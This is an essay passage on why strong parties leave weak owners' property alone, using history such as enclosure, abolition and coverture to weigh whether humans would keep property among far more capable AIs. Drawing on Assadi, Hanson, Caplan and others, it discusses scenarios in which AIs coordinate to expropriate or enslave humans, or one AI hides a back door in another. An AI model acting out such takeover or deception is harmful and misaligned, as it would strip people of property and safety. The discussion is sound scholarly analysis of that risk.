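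Suppose peace is worth 30 to each side, and a war in which both attack is worth 10 to each. If only one side attacks, it gets 40 and the other gets 0. An attacker gets 40 instead of 30 if the other side is peaceful, and 10 instead of 0 if the other side also attacks.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that a legal right not to be shut down would solve this. Such a right helps the AI only by making humans worse off, and humans cannot credibly promise to honour it as AIs become more capable. A contract not to destroy each other would not work either, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. For example, an AI could supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides can expect many more like it.

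If those future deals add 50 to the value of peace for each side, peace is worth 80 to each, while a successful first strike is still worth only 40. Attacking is still the better response to a side that is about to attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. AIs that own property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the argument assumes each side has something valuable to offer the other. They think humans may have something to offer for much longer than many people expect, but do not claim they always will. They rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce either ten tonnes of zinc or research worth 1,000, while a person can produce one tonne of zinc. If ten people make the zinc, the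 machine can spend the hour on research, and it gains as long as it pays them less than 1,000 in total. Thompson uses the same principle to explain why an ASI would want human output.

But people also use land, food and energy. If the resources that keep ten people alive could run a second machine, the AI might prefer the machine. Comparative advantage explains why an AI would trade with people it has to leave alone, but it gives the AI no reason to leave them alone if it wants their land. Mohseni's limit on exchange starts from a similar point.

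### Owners who produce nothing

A government that punishes theft can protect owners whether or not they work. Without such a government, the humans in Thompson's account are safe only because they can move, reduce or withhold future production that the ASI wants. Thompson also considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, and suggests that they could bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

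A retired miner with a store of refined zinc worth 100 cannot threaten to stop producing it, because it already exists. A tax of 40 a year would empty the store in the third year and raise no more than 100 in total, so a ruler who would rather have the zinc sooner will take it all today. If the miner also owns a house that earns 5 a year in rent, a 40 per cent tax on the rent brings the ruler 2 a year, while owning the house would bring the ruler 5. If the house earns the same rent whoever owns it, the ruler gains more by seizing it than by taxing it, however patient the ruler is.

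Olson's secure ruler would hesitate for a different reason. Other people, whose investments the ruler hopes to profit from, might see what happened to the miner and stop investing. This protects the miner only if those people identify with him. If they don't, the ruler could take the property of someone who no longer brings him profit without causing others to produce less.

Even productive people may keep little. Landowners needed the cottager's labour but did not need him to have a cow, and losing the cow, if anything, made him more available for work. The profit view explains his case well if we take it to predict that the strong will protect his ability to work rather than his property.

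Olson notes that hunter-gatherers rarely kept slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Farming made captives profitable to keep. Thompson accepts that an ASI might enslave humans, and expects it to provide food, healthcare and education whenever the gain in output exceeds the expense. It would have no reason for pointless cruelty, but the people it enslaved would own nothing. Property owners who are profitable to the strong are not permanently safe either. Medieval rulers, for example, confiscated the wealth of Jewish lenders.

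The retired American's pension is harder to explain on this view, since a government that cared only about her future output would stop paying it. The government might still keep paying to reassure younger workers.

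## The view that property is a rule the strong cannot safely break

A government might keep paying a retired worker only to reassure younger ones. The general-rule argument applies this reasoning to all property. Its defenders claim that taking from one owner makes every owner less secure, so the strong leave even a helpless person's property alone for their own sake. If they are right, a ninety-year-old widow's savings are safe without a vote, a skill or a protector, as long as she holds them under the same rule as people whose work and investment the government depends on.

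### A convention among rough equals

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, described property as a human invention rather than an instinct. Goods are scarce and easy to carry off, so people who could not trust their neighbours would have to spend their time guarding what they had. Each person gains by leaving the neighbours' goods alone, provided the neighbours do the same, and this requires no promises. Hume compared it to two men rowing a boat. As *Self-Interest and Social Order in Classical Liberalism* explains, each man pulls because he expects the other to, and both adjust as they go.

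Hume knew that the rule sometimes gives bad results. A judge who returns a fortune to a miser may do the public no good in that case. Hume thought people should keep the rule even then, because everyone benefits from the whole scheme, and the scheme would not survive if people made an exception whenever one looked useful.

Hume later argued in *Of Justice* that justice originates only in its usefulness to society. He imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak to resist them, or even to make anyone regret mistreating them. He thought humans ought to treat such creatures gently, but that the creatures could not own anything. People who keep a convention for mutual benefit have no obvious reason to include someone who can neither help nor threaten them. Hume therefore did not think that the rule protects the helpless, and his successors have to show that the strong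 cannot exclude the helpless without damaging the rule among themselves.

### What counts as a breach

Neighbours of similar strength can enforce a convention by retaliating, but subjects of a ruler with an army can enforce one only by acting together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler respects limits only when it is in his interest, and it is only if he expects enough citizens to resist a breach. Each citizen will resist only if he expects others to join him, so citizens need to agree in advance on what counts as a breach.

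Suppose a ruler takes 10 from the northern half of a country. Resistance costs each half 1, and it succeeds only if both halves resist. The southerners have lost nothing, so they save 1 by not resisting. They will resist only if they think the ruler will take from them next or the northerners will help them in return later. The ruler can make resistance even less attractive to them by giving them 3 of the 10. Weingast thinks citizens will find it hard to resolve such asymmetries without some central means of coordination. A written constitution can help by specifying in advance which acts both halves should treat as an attack on everyone.

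English squires did not see the cottagers' loss of the common as an attack on themselves, because Parliament had passed an Act, as the rules required, and they could tell that the next Act would not take their parks.

### When breaking the rule pays

The argument becomes easier to judge once we write it down. Let *g* be what a strong party gains by taking an asset. Let *V* be what secure property is worth to that party, counting all its future benefits. Let *p* be the extra chance that the taking will make the whole rule unravel. The strong party abstains if

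*pV* ≥ *g*.

With *g* = 5 and *V* = 200, the risk of unravelling deters the taking if its probability is above *g*/*V*, or 2.5 per cent. A 5 per cent chance is therefore enough, because the expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain of 5, but a 1 per cent chance means an expected loss of only 2.

| Situation | Gain (*g*) | Value of secure property to the taker (*V*) | Chance of unravelling (*p*) | Expected loss (*pV*) | Result |
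|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other owners identify with the victim | 5 | 200 | 0.05 | 10 | Abstains |
| Other owners see the victim as different | 5 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | Takes |
| Others see the victim as different, but there is little to take | 1 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 | Abstains |
| Others identify with the victim, but one of ten strong parties acts alone | 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 | Takes |

The bottom row shows a free-rider problem. Ten equally strong parties share the benefit of secure property, but if one of them steals, he keeps everything he takes. He would hold back only if the chance of unravelling were at least 25 per cent. The other nine bear most of the risk and get none of the loot, so they have good reason to stop him unless he shares it with them.

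The size of *p* depends on how other owners explain what happened to the victim. Suppose a king seizes the warehouses of a hundred merchants. If he appears to have picked them at random, the other merchants will start hiding their goods. If all hundred are foreigners, the native merchants may carry on as before, although the king has taken just as much. Foreigners are then a separable group, meaning owners so clearly distinct that others can watch them lose their property without fearing they will be next. The best evidence of how small *p* is for such groups comes from the history of expropriated minorities.

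A taker can also lower *p* by taking property gradually. A special levy of 2 per cent a year on a group's land would take half of it in about 35 years. Other owners who would have protested against a sudden seizure of half the land might never agree on which year the breach occurred.

### Choosing a country to retire in

Hanson applied the idea to AI in "Prefer Law to Values", a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. When he asked his students what sort of robots they would want in future, most wanted weak, short-lived ones of low status. Experts at a workshop accepted powerful robots but insisted that they have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing, and he compared the choice to moving abroad. Someone who had to move would want friends, low prices and protection from thieves. She would not look for a country of short and sickly people, or study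 surveys of the inhabitants' opinions. A retiree could even ignore whether anyone there valued her skills.

Hanson argues that humans living among far more capable robots would be in the retiree's position. They would need robots to obey the law and, above all, to keep the peace with humans under the same law robots use among themselves. A shared law raises *p*, because robots could not weaken it for humans without weakening it for each other. But the analogy also suggests how this might fail, since a retiree abroad is a foreigner and countries can write separate rules for foreigners. Thailand bars most foreigners from owning land, with no evident harm to Thais' own titles.

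Hanson returned to the subject in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson expects ems to run about a thousand times faster than humans and to do nearly all the work, while humans live on their investments. He gives two reasons why people today do not kill retirees and take their savings. Doing so would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone uses, and retirees have relatives and friends who still work. Hanson admits that workers today expect to retire, whereas ems do not expect to become human. But old ems would also retire and be vulnerable in similar ways. *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth* (Hanson 2016) adds that retired ems would run slowly, so they and humans would face the same danger from wars and revolutions among fast ems. Hanson therefore expects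 retired ems to help humans keep the em world stable. He also thinks ems could easily buy most of the Earth but would not care enough to do so, which in effect means that he thinks *g* is small.

The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) objected that this offers little comfort because ems live so fast that thousands of years of their history would pass in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humans, the chance would be about 40 per cent per human year.

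That figure requires about a hundred em generations a year, but Hanson's numbers imply only five to ten. He expects an em's career to last a century or two, and at a thousand times human speed, a thousand em years pass in each human year. Ten generations a year would bring the annual risk down to 5 per cent. That still adds up to 40 per cent over a decade, so the objection survives this correction. A weaker point is Caplan's assumption that every generation faces the same risk. Fifty generations of keeping the rule might make the fifty-first more attached to it.

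In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. He expected the age of em to last only a year or two of human time, and could say little about what would follow. Caplan answered that, by his own calculation, humans would die within that first year, and asked what was wrong with it. Caplan doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks people would choose docile humans to copy.

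### The Alaska question

Guive Assadi's essay *The case for AI property rights*, first published in 2025 and last edited in January 2026, gives the fullest version of the argument. Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if they destroyed the legal system. Salib and Goldstein propose something similar, but they rely on AIs wanting to trade with humans, whereas Assadi wants an argument that still works when human labour is worthless.

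Assadi begins by asking why the rest of the United States does not expropriate Alaska. Leaving aside federal land, Alaska's wealth is roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. The law forbids taking it, but the other forty-nine states could amend the Constitution, and Alaskans could not win the war that followed. Other Americans care about Alaskans to some degree, but the main reason, according to Assadi, is that a total expropriation would destroy trust in property everywhere. People would fear being next, and even those who felt safe would find less to buy, since others would stop working and investing. If secure property is worth $100 trillion to the other Americans, a 1 per cent chance of losing it would cancel the gain.

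Alaska is an easy case for this argument because people in other states with small populations, such as Wyoming and Hawaii, would almost certainly see themselves in the Alaskans' place. Alaskans also have bargaining power of their own, since they work, vote and own many guns.

Assadi then discusses War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops from peasants and tried to abolish private trade. Lenin reportedly predicted that within six months Russia would be the greatest state in the world. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Lenin gave up the policy within a few years.

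Russia was also fighting a civil war after a ruinous world war, so the policy cannot account for all of this. Even if it did, we would learn about *V* and very little about *p*. The Bolsheviks took from factory owners, traders and the peasants who grew the food, all at once. Their failure shows how much a country can lose when nobody's property is safe, but not that taking from one idle group would make everyone else's property unsafe.

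### Why people who live on capital might be safe

Assadi needs a further argument to extend the case of Russian peasants to humans who own shares and land but produce nothing. He describes secure property as a focal point, a solution that people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it. Drivers keep to one side of the road for the same reason. On this account, the rule does not depend on affection, shared values, trade or a balance of force. It does not depend on instinct either, since hunter-gatherer bands often forced a good hunter to share his kill, first through ridicule and sometimes eventually through murder. Modern property therefore seems to have spread because it is useful, and AIs could find it useful too.

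If AIs hold their wealth under this rule, expropriating humans would show every AI that the rule has exceptions. Assadi imagines them adapting Martin Niemöller's lines about the Nazis, "first they came for the humans, and I did not speak out". Niemöller, a pastor, at first supported Hitler but became a dissident when the persecution reached Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation.

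Niemöller's story also counts against the argument, because the persecution of other people did not alarm him and he turned against the regime only when it reached people he regarded as his own.

Assadi recognizes that AIs would keep the present rule only if switching to another would leave them worse off, and he considers three ways in which it might not.

A single AI might become stronger than everyone else combined, and it would then have no other agents to alarm and no need for a property system. This could happen if AI improved its own software in an accelerating loop, so that each doubling of total research effort doubled the software's efficiency more than once. Assadi thinks recent data make such returns about as likely as not. But recent progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, which a sudden burst of research could not expand in time, so he puts the chance of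 explosive self-improvement at 5 to 10 per cent. Because AIs become good at some tasks long before others, he expects them to enter the economy gradually and acquire property under human law along the way.

AIs might also become so good at cooperating that they no longer need property rules, or need them only among themselves. Assadi doubts this, because AIs would still face commitment problems and might be unable to verify each other's claims. For example, two AIs might jointly build a third to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it. He adds that a large gap in sophistication need not end in theft. His example is Amazon, which coordinates hundreds of thousands of people but leaves a man selling ice cream on the beach alone. The example is weaker than it looks, because Amazon has no army and the ice-cream seller lives under a government that could punish Amazon.

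The remaining possibility is a rule that protects only the property of AIs. Assadi asks why AIs would draw that line, when mixed groups of humans and AIs would share interests against other mixed groups. He thinks the division would become natural mainly if humans denied AIs any rights, since slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. He also argues from colonial history that near-total expropriation is rare, though this depends on how one counts partial takings.

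This last exception is the hardest to dismiss. An AI could presumably tell easily whether a victim was human, so a rule protecting only AIs' property would be as easy to recognize as the current one. If every AI expected the others to adopt it, they could take everything humans own while *p* stayed close to zero.

### Cutting off the useless

Filan also argues that property is valuable because it lets people who do useful things plan and invest. If humans do nothing useful, taking their property would not reduce planning or investment. He can imagine AIs taking property only from those who produce nothing, a line obvious enough that productive AIs would have no reason to fear for their own.

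In reply, Assadi imagines three kinds of AI, the weakest of which does simple work and saves its wages. When better AIs make it obsolete, it will own property but be of no use to anyone, like the humans. An AI that expects this has reason to oppose a norm that allows everything to be taken from owners who are not useful. This is role reversal, the prospect that those who are strong today will later be weak. Retirement among humans is a better test of it than anything AIs have done so far.

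The reply works only if AIs keep becoming obsolete. Filan thinks this could plausibly continue for a long time, though he suspects that designers might eventually run out of improvements. He also points out that people could design AIs to be easy to upgrade, whereas human brains did not evolve that way. Assadi answers that fashions and ways of organizing companies would keep changing even if technology stopped advancing, so an AI that had mastered engine design could still lose its job.

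Assadi suggests that even if the best AIs know they will never be obsolete, they might still fear a general strike. In Filan's version of the example, the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do 40 per cent. If the best expropriate the humans, the weaker ones may conclude that they are next and refuse to work for the same wages. Filan replies that the best AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror can do with captured land. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy the computers first. Small models may also remain the cheapest way to do simple work, so the best AIs would have to replace any they eliminated.

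By this stage, humans are safe because the weaker AIs could go on strike. Those AIs will strike only if they see themselves and humans as one group, and so think they might be the next to lose their property. They could just as well see humans as a different kind of thing. Taking humans' property because they are useless would threaten any AI that expects to become useless, but taking it because they are human would not. The strong can choose which reason to give, and they would presumably choose the second.

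Filan observes that few people have stopped eating pork to set a good precedent, even though pigs do not want to die and humans may soon live beside much more capable beings. He believes that even among people who work on AI risk, most are not vegetarians. Assadi responds that most people have never considered the idea, whereas AIs will know that stronger AIs are coming. Assadi adds that pigs have never taken part in a system of mutual restraint. Both differences are real, but the example still suggests that fear of distant successors does not restrain people much when the victims are easy to tell apart from themselves.

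Filan also worries that one expropriation could lead to others. Even if expropriation is irrational, each of many AIs might have a 0.5 per cent chance of attempting it, which is Caplan's figure, and the first success would leave the others with less reason to hold back. Assadi calls this somewhat concerning and hopes AIs would police one another. A rule that unravels easily deters rational takers better, because *p* is high, but one reckless taker can destroy it. Assadi puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or slavery at around 5 to 10 per cent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

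### Why would they respect our law at all?

Some critics reject the premise that property rights would hold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* collects several of their objections in its response to an essay in which Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel imagine humans owning whole galaxies through their investments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained that such writers treat human property law as a law of physics. He compared this to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that property had not historically been robust to changes of this size.

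Yudkowsky was not replying to Assadi, and Assadi does not assume that law binds anyone by itself. The comparison with the sea fits a single dominant AI, which Assadi already treats as an exception. It fits less well if many AIs own things and need to deal with one another, since they would have their own reasons to want property law. Habryka's remark is a historical claim, and it would bear on Assadi's argument only if property rights failed for weak owners while surviving for strong ones.

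Mowshowitz does name Assadi, and makes that claim. He expects AIs at some point to coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups that had little power but a large share of the wealth, though he gives no examples. He also sees a dilemma in the proposal, because AIs would find it hard to do business without property rights, but he thinks that if they had them they would end up owning all the capital, even if they never took anything from humans.

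That second outcome could make humans safer. If *p* is 0.01, the strong abstain only while the weak own less than a hundredth of what secure property is worth to the strong. If humans' share of wealth kept shrinking towards nothing, they would eventually fall below that threshold. Mowshowitz suspects that AIs would act before then if humans were not losing their wealth fast enough.

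## The view that law and conscience bind the strong

Power, profit and fear of a bad precedent give the strong selfish reasons to leave a weak owner's property alone, but they might also do so because they think taking it would be wrong. Or they might need courts to make their own power look legitimate, and then have to obey those courts themselves. On this view, a ninety-year-old widow keeps her savings because officials believe the money is hers and a judge would agree.

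### Law that must sometimes be just

The historian E. P. Thompson made a famous case for the power of law at the end of *Whigs and Hunters* (1975), a book about a very unjust law, the Black Act of 1723. The Act extended the death penalty to offences such as stealing deer and cutting down trees. The offenders, who blackened their faces as a disguise, had lost customary rights to hunt and forage, often without compensation. Thompson insisted that these customs had been property rights, and that the landowners had merely replaced one definition of property with another.

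E. P. Thompson, a Marxist, called the rule of law "an unqualified human good", though his readers expected him to conclude that law is simply a weapon of the ruling class. Cole (2001) explains his reasoning in *An Unqualified Human Good*. An obviously partial law does nothing to persuade people that their rulers deserve obedience. Law has to seem fair, and Thompson thought it could seem fair only if courts followed their own rules and were sometimes actually just. Commoners who could afford a lawyer did fight for their rights, and some tenants won by citing sixteenth-century precedents. Rulers who had long justified themselves by law became "prisoners of their own rhetoric". When radicals challenged them at the end of the eighteenth century, they could have governed by force, but in his account they submitted to the law to preserve their image of themselves.

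That account of the 1790s is rather generous. Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, note that the government arrested reformers, banned meetings of more than fifty people and widened the definition of treason. But they also say the prime minister, William Pitt, was reluctant to push traditional legal processes too far, which gives E. P. Thompson some support.

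Many of E. P. Thompson's colleagues on the left regarded the argument as a betrayal. Orthodox Marxists held that economic relations determine the law, so a few victories for commoners would only have made it easier to take the forests. The American legal historian Morton Horwitz (1977), in *The Rule of Law*, granted that law restrains power, but argued that it also restrains the benevolent use of power, and that formal equality lets shrewd and wealthy people turn procedure to their advantage. Cole replies that the critics misread Thompson, who meant only that rulers bound by rules, whatever the rules say, differ from rulers who can do as they please. This reading makes Thompson consistent, but a government can follow its own rules and still hang the foresters, so his claim offers them very little.

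The argument also combines two motives for obeying the law. If rulers obey because their subjects would otherwise stop accepting their authority, the subjects have leverage, and the power view already explains the obedience. Such rulers would protect a weak owner only if people whose obedience they needed knew about her and cared. But rulers who have come to believe what they say about justice may restrain themselves even when nobody is watching. The late recognition of native title and the rule against conquering small states are possible examples of this second motive.

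### What Britain paid to end the slave trade

Abolition is a better test of conscience, because Britain gave up valuable trade for the sake of people who had no votes and lived thousands of miles away. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an Act to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. British governments also spent decades using bribes and threats to get other countries to stop.

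Kaufmann and Pape put the cost at 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, although the losses they list add up to 1.95 per cent. By comparison, Norway, the most generous development aid donor, gave about 1 per cent between 1975 and 1996. Around 5,000 Britons died, mainly of disease.

Most of this cost was income that Britain gave up. The navy, courts and diplomacy took only 0.05 per cent of national income, while the loss of the slave trade accounted for 0.55 per cent and lost exports to the West Indies for another 0.54. The total is uncertain because these figures depend on guesses about how trade would have grown without abolition, but the sacrifice was real. The historian Eric Williams had argued that West Indian slavery was already in decline, but Kaufmann and Pape regard that thesis as discredited. Some supporters knew they would lose money. In 1789 a group of 769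 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa.

The movement's core supporters were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. They thought that slavery kept Africans from salvation and that God would punish England for allowing it. They also resented the established church and its aristocratic allies for keeping them out of universities and public office, and West Indian planters for persecuting their missionaries. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the Dissenters cared less about humanity in general than about reforming England, and that this made them willing to sacrifice so much.

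After 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. In elections between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties were 4 to 16 percentage points apart, so both needed the Dissenters' votes. Kaufmann and Pape call the result a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade support for each other's causes. The abolitionists would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so a party that wanted to be associated with them had to accept their demands and could expect few favours in return.

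A prime minister could therefore have supported abolition out of pure self-interest. Enslaved people drew power from voters who acted largely from conscience, mixed with fear of God and resentment of bishops. The power view explains why Parliament listened to these voters, but not why they wanted abolition when it made their sugar more expensive. Enslaved people also had some power of their own. After a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planters' militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned Methodist and Baptist churches, which turned many Britons against the planters.

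Even this movement could not always overcome consumers' interests. Until 1846, import duties protected sugar from Britain's colonies against cheaper, slave-grown sugar, costing British consumers at least £5 million a year. When Parliament equalized the duties, Brazil and Cuba produced much more sugar and bought more slaves. Naval patrols reduced the trade only modestly, although Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that they used more than 14 per cent of the fleet at their peak, and that over the whole campaign they captured about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. The big change came in 1850, when Brazil outlawed the trade after British warships attacked slave ships in its harbours.

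### Who received the twenty million pounds

In 1833 Parliament also voted £20 million in compensation to the slave owners. The people they had enslaved received nothing and had to keep working for them as "apprentices". The apprenticeships were meant to last five to seven years, but another petition campaign ended them in 1838.

Most abolitionists opposed the payment because they thought nobody could legitimately own a person. Working-class radicals did not want their taxes to go to rich planters. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the payment passed largely because Parliament was still full of upper-class men unwilling to set any precedent against private property. By then, the West Indian planters and merchants had only twelve to nineteen firm supporters in the House of Commons, so they could hardly have forced Parliament to pay.

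This is strong evidence for the general-rule argument. Wealthy MPs could see themselves in the planters' position, so taking the planters' property without payment looked dangerous to them. They saw no such danger in leaving the enslaved unpaid, because the law had never treated the labour stolen from enslaved people as their own property. Conscience helps explain why Parliament ended slavery, but not why it compensated the owners instead of the enslaved.

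### Why men gave property rights to wives

The English common law doctrine of coverture treated a married couple as one legal person, represented by the husband. A wife could not own property, make a contract or keep her wages. Neither wives nor single women could vote, but single women could own land and make contracts on nearly the same terms as men. Unmarried women could therefore hold property securely without political power.

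Legislatures elected only by men then gave wives these rights too. Maine let married women own separate property in 1844 and New York followed in 1848. England passed its first Married Women's Property Act in 1870 and extended it in 1882, decades before women could vote in national elections.

Doepke and Tertilt (2009), in *Women's Liberation*, try to explain this without assuming that men had become fairer. In their model, a man would like his own wife to have no rights, but he may gain if other men's wives have them. Each spouse's utility is

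log(own consumption) + σ log(spouse's consumption) + δ log(number of sons, which equals the number of daughters) + γ × (average utility of the children).

Here σ is between 0 and 1, so people value their spouse's consumption less than their own. Mothers have a higher γ than fathers, so they care more about how their children fare. A husband who decides alone gives his wife σ times as much as he consumes. With σ at 0.66, the value in Doepke and Tertilt's numerical example, he consumes about 60 per cent of the couple's total and she consumes 40. If they decide together, each gets half. Total consumption is the same in both cases, so granting women rights reduces his consumption by about a sixth.

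In return, his daughters will get a better deal from their own husbands. This probably won't persuade him unless he cares very much about his children, or treats his wife so badly that he dreads the same treatment for his daughters. Besides, men have always had daughters, but wives had few rights until the age of mass education.

Schooling gives him a stronger reason to give up control. Because mothers care more about their children's welfare, couples who decide together have fewer children and educate them more. A father can pay for his own children's education, but he can't control how other families educate the people his children will marry. A law that gives other men's wives more say in family decisions gives his children better-educated spouses. When the returns to education are high enough, this benefit outweighs the consumption he gives up, provided that men care more than a third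 as much about their children's welfare as women do. If the education of other people's children did not matter to him, high returns to education would make him prefer to keep control.

Politicians talked about children more as the century went on. In 1868, a New York merchant told a House of Commons committee that one purpose of his state's law was to help mothers provide for children whose fathers neglected them. But politicians often give respectable reasons for what they want to do anyway, so this talk may not show why they acted.

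Geddes and Lueck (2001), in *The Gains from Self-Ownership and the Expansion of Women's Rights*, explain the expansion of wives' rights without appealing to affection. They compare a husband under coverture to an employer who owns everything his worker produces. His wife has little reason to work hard or learn a skill, and he can't easily supervise skilled work. As such work becomes more valuable, the couple produces more if she keeps her own earnings, so a husband can gain by giving rights to his own wife. Some wealthy couples had already opted out of coverture through private contracts. Geddes and Lueck find that between 1850 and 1920, states with more city dwellers, more wealth and more girls and women in school were more likely to pass laws giving wives these rights.

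Doepke and Tertilt object that fewer than 5 per cent of married American women were in the labour force at the end of the century. But later evidence on schooling supports Geddes and Lueck. In Doepke and Tertilt's model, women's rights increase boys' and girls' education in the same proportion. Geddes and Lueck's reasoning suggests that girls should gain more, since they will keep what they earn. Geddes, Lueck and Tennyson (2012) tested this in *Human Capital Accumulation and the Expansion of Women's Economic Rights* and found that girls' school attendance rose relative to boys'.

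Neither account requires men to care about women in general. Doepke and Tertilt's requires that they love their own children, and Geddes and Lueck's only that they want a richer household. The Acts are therefore weaker evidence of conscience than abolition is, though some legislators may also have thought coverture unjust. But the Acts show that self-interest can produce a rule that protects people outside the families it was meant to help, because a woman with no living father gained the same rights as a senator's daughter.

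### What the four views predict

Abolition and the property Acts both involved mixed motives, so it is useful to look at where the four views disagree. The conscience view makes a definite prediction only if people stated their belief in the owner's rights before they were tempted to take the property. It then predicts that they will leave the property alone even when nobody can force them to. Researchers trying to align AI with human values hope to achieve the same kind of restraint.

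Each row of the table assumes that the owner has no leverage except what that row mentions. The most revealing case would combine several rows. The owner would have a valuable asset and no protector, be of no use to others, belong to a separable group, and face people who will never be in her position. Only the conscience view predicts that she would keep her property.

| Situation | Protection follows power | The strong protect what they profit from | Property is a rule that is dangerous to break | Law and conscience bind the strong |
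|---|---|---|---|---|
| The asset gains value | She loses it once it is worth more than her allies can make the taking cost | She loses it, unless it is productive only in her hands | She keeps it until the gain exceeds the risk to the takers' own property | She keeps it, or sells at a price she freely accepts |
| The owner stops being useful | She loses it if her usefulness was her only leverage | She loses it | She keeps it if other owners expect to become useless too | She keeps it |
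| The group is separable | No change, unless the group loses allies | The strong tax the group more heavily than themselves | She loses it | She keeps it if people already believed that the rule covered her group |
| Roles can reverse | No change until the weak actually gain power | No change | She becomes safer | No change, since she was already safe |
| No outside protector exists | She loses it | She keeps only what brings the strong more in her hands than in theirs | She keeps it while the strong need one another to respect property | She keeps it |

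## What happens when a weak owner's land becomes valuable

The four views imply different outcomes for a weak owner whose property suddenly becomes more valuable. Land is a good way to test them because its price can multiply in a few years while its owner stays as weak as before.

### How English landowners enclosed a parish

Grain prices rose in England in the later eighteenth century, steeply so during the wars with France that began in 1793, and common pasture began to look like wasted ploughland. But without Parliament's help, landowners could enclose a whole parish only if they all agreed, so a single smallholder could block it. Parliament removed that veto by passing more than 5,000 enclosure Acts, most of them between 1750 and 1830.

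*The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2024) describes how landowners sought an enclosure through Parliament. Those who wanted one hired a lawyer to draft a Bill, held a public meeting, and posted their petition on the church door for three summer Sundays. They sent Parliament the Bill with a list of every landowner in the parish, the value of each holding, and whether its owner consented, objected or had no opinion. A committee of MPs checked the Bill against Parliament's standing rules. Parliament set no official threshold for consent until 1836, but in practice the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land by value had to agree.

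Suppose three families own land worth £800 a year and forty smallholders own land worth £200. The three families hold 80 per cent of the value, so they can enclose the parish even if all forty smallholders object. Landless labourers were not on the list of owners, and they could expect little help from their MP. Fewer than 10 per cent of people could vote, about 85 per cent of elections were uncontested, and the average MP represented 387 parishes.

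The Act named commissioners, usually three, who had a surveyor map the parish and then held meetings where people could claim their rights. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a court. The commissioners then abolished the common rights, replaced scattered strips with compact farms, and laid out new roads. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, where enclosure began in the 1790s, three families owned 63 per cent of the parish afterwards. A couple from one of these families had owned the tithe, a right to a tenth of the parish's produce, and the commissioners gave them land in exchange.

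### Why the landlord got the cottager's pasture

A legal right of common normally belonged to a property. A house might carry the right to graze two cows, and the commissioners gave the owner of the house land in exchange for that right. If a labourer rented the house, his landlord received the new plot and the labourer lost the pasture. A family that had cut fuel on the heath for generations, but had no such house, could show only that nobody had stopped them. Heldring and colleagues note that commissioners spent a long time asking residents who used the common and for what. But some rights were much easier to prove than others, and commissioners did not compensate every right.

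Most historians now think enclosure involved little corruption. E. P. Thompson, who called it "a plain enough case of class robbery", agreed that landowners had followed fair rules of property, but he objected that property owners had made those rules. The tithe was as old and odd a claim as the right to cut furze, but the law had long recognized it, and its owners were the kind of people who sat in Parliament.

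Small owners with good titles could also lose their land because of the cost of enclosure, as the families at St Neots did. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre on average, including lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences. A farmer with 20 acres owed about £240, almost five times what such a farm earned in a year, and had to pay when the enclosure took place. The Cato Institute brief *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, which covers the same research, cites earlier work showing that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that stayed open.

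Historians disagree about how much labourers lost. Jane Humphries argued in 1990 that the loss of common rights hit women and children hardest, since they did most of the grazing and gathering. She estimated that a cow could be worth nearly half a labourer's wages. Leigh Shaw-Taylor doubted in 2001 that many labourers still kept cows when common rights were lost. In the Midland villages he studied, few of them occupied a house with common rights, and farmers and tradesmen did most of the grazing.

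If Shaw-Taylor is right, the Acts did less to create a landless working class than the Hammonds believed. But his evidence does not support the view that custom protected the poor, since it suggests that most labourers had lost the pasture before Parliament acted or had never had it.

### Did enclosure at least grow more wheat?

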